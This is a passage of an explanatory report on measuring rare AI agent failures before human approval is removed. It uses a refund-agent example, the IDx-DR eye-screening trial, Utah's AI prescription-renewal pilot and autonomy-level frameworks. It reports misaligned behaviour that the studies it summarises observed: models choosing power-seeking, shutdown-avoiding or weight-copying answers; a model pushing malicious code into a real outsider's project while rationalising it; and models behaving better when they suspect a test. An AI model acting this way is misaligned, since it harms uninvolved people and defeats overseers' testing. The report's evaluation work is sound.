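Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 prompts with at least 100 replies to each, and counted any reply that contained a key piece of information. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by about 17 percentage points on average. Forecasts of whether at least one prompt would produce such a reply more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

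The second group of behaviours is closer to the retailer's concerns, because nobody was trying to provoke them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users arrive, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action: gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights elsewhere. The extreme-value forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the log-normal forecasts by 12. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test led the model to choose the misaligned answer, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

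The advantage over the simpler method is therefore modest in those cases. The forecasts did much better at estimating how many system prompts would produce misaligned choices, where they were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal method. However, an agent's choice in a multiple-choice question may not match what it does with real tools.

Forecasts this rough are useful for deciding where to look. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should search for dangerous prompts on a fixed budget, one that could write many prompts or one that would write fewer but better ones. The forecast picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. For the retailer, a forecast of one in 10,000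 that could easily be one in 200 is a reason to investigate before removing the approval step, and only weak support for removing it.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that larger range too, because the line only has to extend somewhat further on a logarithmic scale, but checking this would have required generating billions of prompts.

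### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Collecting thousands of replies to every prompt is expensive, and later researchers have looked for ways around this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals so that it misbehaves more often, collect replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a reply. So if 50 of 500 replies are harmful and all have that ratio, the estimate for the original model is

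(50/500) × (1/1,000) = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, from only 500 replies. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In tests of harmful replies, flattery and hallucination, it matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also study how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. For one request, a model called Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A tester who had used only the original wording would have concluded that the request was safe. Likewise, the retailer's estimate for one version of a complaint is a poor guide to the others.

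They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, with good results. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, since the split was random, contained mostly rewordings of requests that were also in the first. The models were small, did not reason before answering, and answered one message at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that handles a refund in several steps.

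If the altered model nearly always misbehaves in one way, importance sampling can also miss other ways the original model might fail. For instance, an altered refund agent that always overpays would reveal little about how often the original pays the wrong customer. A commenter raised this weakness about a related method in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post.

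Other groups avoid altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample all replies from the original model and, partway through, shift effort towards those that look most likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits a developer worried about false reassurance.

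### When the test contains none of the dangerous kind

All these methods give better estimates for prompts that somebody has thought to test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens to the forecast when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears later. It uses real messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, and measures the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, with 250 prompts in the test and 2,050 afterwards, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

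In that example, the researchers randomly split a single collection of prompts, so the later prompts were of the same general kind as those in the test. The forecast can still fail because a small sample may contain no example of the riskiest type. If the retailer's test included none of the rare gift-card refunds, the line would show only how risk rises among ordinary refunds, and extending it would not predict the risk from gift-card refunds.

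Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast deployment results from test results, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only adjustments that make a task less risky, since a model could otherwise become predictable by becoming uniformly bad. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. For a simple simulated agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, and the agent got better at the task.

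This is encouraging, because managers can plan around an agent whose rare failures they can predict. But the training set must be large enough to include the rare cases that cause these failures. For example, a supplier that has never seen a gift-card refund of this kind can't train its agent to handle one predictably.

### New kinds of input

Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes the prompts that arrive after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. When this holds, the method can extend a test to rare inputs, but not to new kinds of input. For example, scores on honest photographs of broken lamps contain little or no information about forged ones. A trial release gives developers more realistic prompts, but prompts still change as attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for it.

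A small share of unfamiliar cases can dominate an agent's errors. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.1% of familiar requests, as a good test might have shown, and on 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of real requests are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

which is six times the tested figure. Out of 10,000 requests a month, the agent makes about ten mistakes on the 9,900 familiar ones and 50 on the other 100.

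If the supplier halved the agent's error rate on familiar requests, the total would fall only from about 60 mistakes a month to 55. If the share of unfamiliar requests doubled to 2%, perhaps because a new trick had spread among dishonest buyers, the total would rise to about 110 even though the agent had not changed.

Recognising unfamiliar requests would help far more. If the agent recognised 80 of the 100 and passed them to an employee, it would make about ten mistakes on the other 20, and about 20 a month in total. It would also refer some familiar requests unnecessarily. If it referred 2% of them, employees would handle about 280 cases a month, which is still much less work than approving 10,000.

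### Whether agents notice that something is wrong

An 80% detection rate looks optimistic given the Princeton team's results on confidence, in which most models could hardly tell their failures from their successes. But the team tested the models on ordinary tasks, and a model might notice an odd situation more easily than its own mistake.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives small open models a long automated job in which a tool fails only once, and examines whether they treat the failure as something to explain or carry on as if it were routine. The results depended heavily on how the researchers elicited them. Changing how detectable the failure was could affect the results under one way of asking but not under another. So a retailer that asks its agent "Was anything unusual about this request?" in tests but not in daily use may overestimate how often the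 agent will raise a problem unprompted.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to the institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had internet access, and the testers had turned off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with this model, or about one in five, so the behaviour was not rare under these conditions.

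Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation, giving the model more and more information that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Each time, they let the model continue and separately asked it whether continuing would do harm. With about four added pieces of information, the model usually answered yes. With 16, it still went ahead in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and went ahead in the other three.

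Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models compared often went ahead in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of this gap in three models.

An agent can therefore know enough to stop and ask for help, yet fail to use that knowledge while working on a task. As a safeguard, the retailer could have a separate program ask a model whether a large refund looks wrong before it goes out, and hold it for an employee if the answer is yes. The check would have to rely on the facts of the case, not on the agent's account. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and a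 monitor that accepted such arguments would have let the actions through.

### Tests that a model recognises

Mythos 5 had mistaken the real world for part of a test. If a model instead correctly recognises a test and behaves better because of it, that is a problem for anyone who relies on its rating, because the test did not sample how the model behaves in ordinary work.

Newer models behaved much better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack, mentioned possible alignment tests in its reasoning more often than earlier models did. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the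 comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), which the institute published in December 2026, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese news site ifeng.

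A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and had an AI judge decide whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

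The size of the effect matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%

If the model has the same suspicion in only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in about 1.8% of them, ten times the measured rate. Running the same test a million times would make the 0.18% figure more precise but no closer to 1.8%. The forecasting method would not help either, because it would extrapolate from how the model behaves when it is suspicious.

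Testers could look only at the runs with no written sign that the model suspected a test. That might leave 40 of 1,000 runs, and even if the model failed in none of them, its failure rate could still be about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, its bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about a real person. A manager needs to see good behaviour before removing an approval step, but good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

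The retailer can avoid much of this problem by using its own live requests as evidence. While employees still approve every refund, they could thoroughly investigate a random 1,000 of the agent's proposals. If the agent's true error rate is 0.6% rather than the 0.1% measured in testing, they should find about six errors instead of one. They would find four or more about 85% of the time at the higher rate, but only 2% of the time at the lower one. The sample would include unfamiliar requests in their real proportion, at least until customers changed their behaviour again.

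## Medical AI that was allowed to act without a doctor

Utah has taken an approach much like the retailer's audit of live requests, in which employees still approved every refund. It has agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, with doctors checking every renewal at first and only a sample later. By contrast, IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, had to pass a trial before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The trial's pass marks were set in advance.

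### How the IDx-DR trial worked

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Treatment for this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, works best when it is found early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs each eye twice. According to Retinal Physician, the software then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back for another test in 12 months.

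*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults at ten primary-care sites, all with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took the pictures that the software analyzed. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those images without knowing the software's result. The trial treated the readers' majority verdict as the correct diagnosis.

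IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial and employed some of the researchers. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

Halfway through the study, the researchers began looking for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. These patients accounted for 101 of the 198 cases of disease in the final analysis. The retailer could similarly search its files for gift-card refunds instead of waiting for a random sample to include some. This method changes the mix of cases, so the researchers had planned to statistically correct the program's measured performance on healthy patients.

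### Two separate pass marks

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. "Disease" here means retinopathy that is worse than mild, including swelling at the centre of the retina.

| Measure | Floor to beat | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) | Patients classified correctly |
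|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 556 of 621 |

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives the targets of 85% and 82.5% as the performance thresholds. The formal statistical test used the lower floors instead, and both measures exceeded them with the required 97.5% confidence. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish with the same confidence that the program finds more than 85% of cases.

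The trial counted as a success only if the program passed on both measures. A program that found just 60% of the diseased patients but cleared 99% of the healthy ones would have failed. Yet because most patients were healthy, it would have classified 89.6% of all patients correctly, slightly more than IDx-DR's 89.0%. This weakest-aspect rule is practical here because the task has only two measures, each based on hundreds of patients.

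IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 diseased patients, or about one in eight. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings may find what the first one missed. Eye doctors also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors found between 33% and 73% of cases by examining patients themselves. If half of 100 people with the disease went for an exam and the doctor found 73% of their cases, about 37 people would get a diagnosis. If a clinic screened all 100 with IDx-DR, about 87 would. The comparison is rough because the trial did not test doctors alongside the program.

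Repeating the test on the same day would rarely catch a miss. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time, not counting a few sets of photographs the program rejected. Another test a year later is more useful because the disease may have become easier to see. The program found every patient in the trial whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced stage, including all 16 with the most severe form. But with only 16 such cases, a program that misses 17% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

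### Excluded patients and unusable images

The trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people who had already had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. It also excluded people already diagnosed with certain conditions, such as macular oedema, and those whose eyes were too sensitive to light for the camera.

The operating conditions in the authorisation closely follow the trial. The program is authorised for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA also required a protocol for deciding when a software change is large enough to need a new submission. A similar protocol would have been appropriate for Waymo's August 2025 update.

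IDx-DR checks whether the photographs are good enough before it looks for disease. In the trial, the operator could try three times. If the images were still inadequate, the operator put in drops to widen the patient's pupils and could try three more times. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. If the program still could not produce a result, it reported insufficient quality. The FDA's instructions are to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

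The images were unreadable for 33 of the 852 patients whom the expert readers had graded, and ten of the 33 had the disease. Because an unreadable image leads to a referral, the clinic would catch all ten, bringing the total to 183 of 208 diseased patients, or 88%. If the program had treated unreadable images as healthy eyes, it would have found only 173, or 83%. The extra referrals amount to only about 4% of patients.

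Another 40 patients had no completed grade from the expert readers, so the main analysis left them out too. (The FDA's summary divides the same 73 missing patients into 38 and 35.) If the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% floor. But almost half of the missing patients had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis. Black patients made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the rest, though Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race.

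### IDx-DR in ordinary clinics

The trial took place in working clinics, where the program missed about 13% of cases. An almost identical version had missed about 3% in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to photographs taken by beginners, a less selected group of patients, and a stricter standard for judging the program's answers. Experts in the laboratory study had judged the same flat images as the program, whereas those in the trial used wider, three-dimensional images that showed disease the program's camera could not capture.

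Since then, IDx-DR has become LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye exam to 100%. This is a benefit because patients who never have an exam get no diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that the screening is accurate. The 2018 authorisation also doesn't cover children.

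The same review cites a test of a competing program, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national programme. EyeArt found 95.7% of the cases that needed a referral. Any program can find more disease by referring more healthy people, so this figure alone doesn't show that EyeArt is the better program.

Clinics that use these programs will seldom learn how many cases the programs miss, because a patient with a negative result goes home for a year and no expert regrades the photographs. Measuring sensitivity again requires another study with expert readers. The maker of IDx-DR ran one at eight primary-care sites in 2023 to test a version for a new camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this version, which uses a cheaper, handheld camera that takes only one picture per eye and covers less of the retina.

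### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the program had begun the month before. Renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to the department, and patients who can't get one in time may miss doses.

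*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) also lists treatments for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder among the exclusions.

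A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and other medicines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

The system must pass a case to a doctor if the facts conflict, the case falls outside its guidelines, or Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Medical Economics (2026) reports that worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions also trigger a referral. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

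The agreement removes the doctor's approval in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement requires doctors to review renewals for 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a stricter rule that also appears in other accounts, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

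Unlike the FDA's trial, the agreement has no numerical pass marks. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum rate of agreement for moving to the next phase.

### What 250 reviews can establish

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors, the 3/n formula would give an upper bound of

3/250 = 1.2%

so the system could still make up to about 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A clean record through phase 2 would cover 1,250 patients and lower the bound to 0.24%, or 24 mistakes in 10,000.

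The difference between the two versions of the rule matters most for the riskier drugs. Suppose 4% of patients take a blood thinner. A review of 250 patients would include about ten of them, and if doctors found no errors in those ten reviews, they still could not rule out an error rate of 26%. If doctors had to review 250 renewals in each class and again found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for blood thinners would be 1.2%, the same as for any other class.

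Even the stricter rule could miss a rare drug interaction. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 is dangerous because the patient has recently started a second drug, and the system approves all of these. There is an 88% chance that the first 250 patients include no such case, and a 54% chance that the first 1,250 include none. If the system then handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would approve about 50 dangerous ones. Doctors reviewing 5% of renewals would very probably see at least one of the 50 within the year, but that patient would already have had the prescription, and so would most of the others.

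Counting clean reviews is a poor way to test for drug interactions, because a list of 190 drugs contains 17,955 possible pairs, far more than 250 patients could cover. A better test for known interactions is to check that the software looks up every pair correctly, which engineers can do without waiting for patients. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, says the system checks interactions at every renewal.

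A drug interaction lookup works only if the system knows about both drugs. Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner apixaban, but pharmacy records don't show ibuprofen bought at a supermarket. If the patient forgets to mention it, the system may approve the renewal. A reviewing doctor who reads the same incomplete history may agree, and the approval would then be counted as a success.

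### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors were still approving everything. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

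Out of 1,000 requests, the system therefore recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor approved about 655 of them and the second another 43, which leaves about 22 that neither approved. A doctor who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a mistake, but the 1.2% bound assumes a clean record, which this is not. At the same rate, 10,000 recommended renewals would include about 300 that neither doctor would have approved on the information available.

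The 97% figure is also generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Reviewing a random sample of the approved renewals again might have found problems the first doctor missed. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and they covered only a small number of cases. The state has since started an independent review.

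The system sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a wait, but the system would then approve the kinds of cases it had previously referred to a doctor as a precaution, and the five months of results would no longer describe the system in use. IDx-DR's developers could not make such a change during their trial, because the contractor had locked the software.

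About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Disagreements between the system and its doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

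Utah had authorised the system in principle to act without a doctor's approval. But after seven months the pilot was still in phase 1, so no patient had yet depended on the system alone.

### The doctors' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The five people overseeing the program are AI specialists, and none is a doctor.

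The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It adds that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use alone. The ibuprofen example supports this, since the system and its reviewers can miss the same fact. Other critics accept AI prescribing in principle. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that AI prescribers should face standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

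The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the results and later set up a working group with it. Their main argument is sound for phase 1, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal.

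A second reply, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), goes further and points out that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics suppose. Busy clinics approve them in batches, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. Missed medication is also estimated to cause around 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills, and says Doctronic can remove at least one of them.

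However, the office conceded that missing health records matter most in the long-term conditions Doctronic treats, because a patient's kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit. But requiring records could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care doctor. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, and record the reason when they decline.

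The office took some of the objections to individual drugs more seriously. It proposed dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several other drugs. Patients on apixaban and two similar drugs would need recent laboratory results on file before a renewal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine tests. Doctors had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but their review left these risks in place.

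The memo also criticises Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals. The maker of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts liability in its contracts for the program's results.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state has since widened its experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, and KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah has authorised an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, all of which doctors must review.

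### Cases outside the approved conditions

Both schemes handle some unusual cases with simple checks that don't require understanding why a case is unusual. IDx-DR rejects a blurred photograph, and Doctronic's system can compare a drug's name with a list.

A patient whose eyes IDx-DR can't read should get another test or see a specialist. But if Doctronic's system can't read a pill bottle or match the name on it to the patient, under the agreement it apologises and gives an email address for technical support. The patient may ask for a doctor, but the system doesn't arrange one automatically. Stopping the renewal prevents a wrong one but may leave someone without their blood-pressure pills.

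Both systems can also miss problems they were not designed to find. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. The program was working as designed, since it looks only for diabetic retinopathy, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the program does not screen for other diseases. In its announcement, reproduced by Drug Discovery and Development, the agency tells patients to have complete eye exams at 40 and 60, and whenever they have symptoms.

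Doctronic's system has the harder job, because it is easier to tell whether a photograph of the retina is sharp enough than whether a patient has left something out of a medical history. Under the state's proposal for blood thinners, the system would depend less on noticing such gaps, because before each renewal it would have to ask about unusual bleeding, planned surgery and painkillers such as ibuprofen. If the patient answered yes to any of these questions, the case would go to a doctor.

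## Rules that set permission separately from capability

The FDA and Utah each permitted an AI system to do one job under stated conditions, without relying on a general grade of its capability. Others have tried to write rules of this kind for any agent, in which someone decides how much the agent may do alone and its capability only limits or informs that decision. Google DeepMind's autonomy table instead starts with the autonomy that each capability level makes possible.

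### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice that an agent's developers make. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one work alone on a simple, well-defined job. The paper's five levels describe what the user does. It illustrates them with an imagined agent that has the same model and tools at every level, and whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

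| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request | Approval before the agent acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two agree on a plan, divide the work and proceed in parallel | The ability to take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | A way to give detailed feedback |
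| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format | Approval of consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its log | An emergency off switch |

The user of a Level 5 agent can shut it off but can't correct it, which is a stricter definition of "autonomous" than most. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

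The levels are also broad. Level 4 probably covers both the retailer's present arrangement, in which an employee approves every refund, and one in which the agent sends refunds below $100 without approval and asks about the rest. Moving from the first to the second could remove thousands of approvals a month without changing the level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort companies' agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried the five roles in a draft survey of programmers, but the three people who tested the draft found the roles slow and difficult to interpret. Although this is a small sample, all three were the kind of people who would have to choose a level.

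### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent will behave at a certain level and no higher. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

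Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the retailer gave its refund agent a new tool for editing customers' accounts, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal for minor updates. This is practical but risky, because a certifier might well have classed Waymo's August 2025 release as minor, and after that release the cars began passing stopped school buses.

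Other companies' agents could also read the certificate. A retailer that receives a refund claim from a customer's personal agent could check whether that agent normally asks a person before it acts. The certificate is evidence about when an agent involves people. It would not show whether the claim was true, because an agent that always asks for approval can still propose the wrong refund.

### Assisted evaluation

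Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation for finding an agent's level. The tester chooses a success threshold, T, and then the agent attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user joins in, at first only to approve or reject actions, as at level 4. In later rounds the user gives advice, then shares the work, until the agent reaches T. The user's recorded involvement in the successful round determines the level.

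The refund agent might get 94% of test cases right alone, 98% when a tester approves or rejects its proposals, and 99.5% when the tester also gives advice. It would then be level 5 if T is 90%, level 4 if T is 97%, and level 3 if T is 99%. Feng and colleagues don't say what T should be, so whoever sets it largely decides the agent's level.

The test also fits awkwardly with their main argument, that autonomy can change while capability stays the same. It assigns levels by how much help an agent needs, and needing less help is a capability. If the supplier improved the refund agent until it scored 98% alone, above the 97% threshold, the agent would rise from level 4 to level 5 even if it still asked an employee before every payment. An agent that is often wrong and never asks for help might get no level, because it would fall below the threshold T in the first round and have no way to accept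 help in the others.

One can defend using the test to set a ceiling. A certifier who has to state the highest acceptable level needs to know how little help still gives good results, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure that because agents work alone in them. But such a ceiling is another capability grade, measured in help instead of percentiles or hours. The certifier would need a separate test of whether the agent stays below the ceiling. For example, the certifier could send the agent 300 refund requests above its payment limit and check that it asks for approval each time. If it asked all 300 times, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of not asking at 1%.

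A demanding threshold would also require many trials in assisted evaluation. Supporting a success rate of 99.9% takes about 3,000 error-free trials in a single round, and an agent that turned out to be level 1 would need five rounds. To reduce this work, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and using another AI system as the standby user. Simulating the user could distort the result, however, because an AI system that reads every proposal carefully may catch mistakes that a tired employee would approve.

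### ExxonMobil's ceiling

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, criticises the five user roles for lacking a procedure for choosing among them. The company's own framework includes such a procedure and uses two scales, C for capability and A for permitted autonomy.

| Step | What the agent can do (C) | What the company lets it do (A) |
|---|---|---|
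| 1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Single tasks that a person starts |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or other protection |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue goals within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
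| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run whole operations | Make decisions within policies that people have set |

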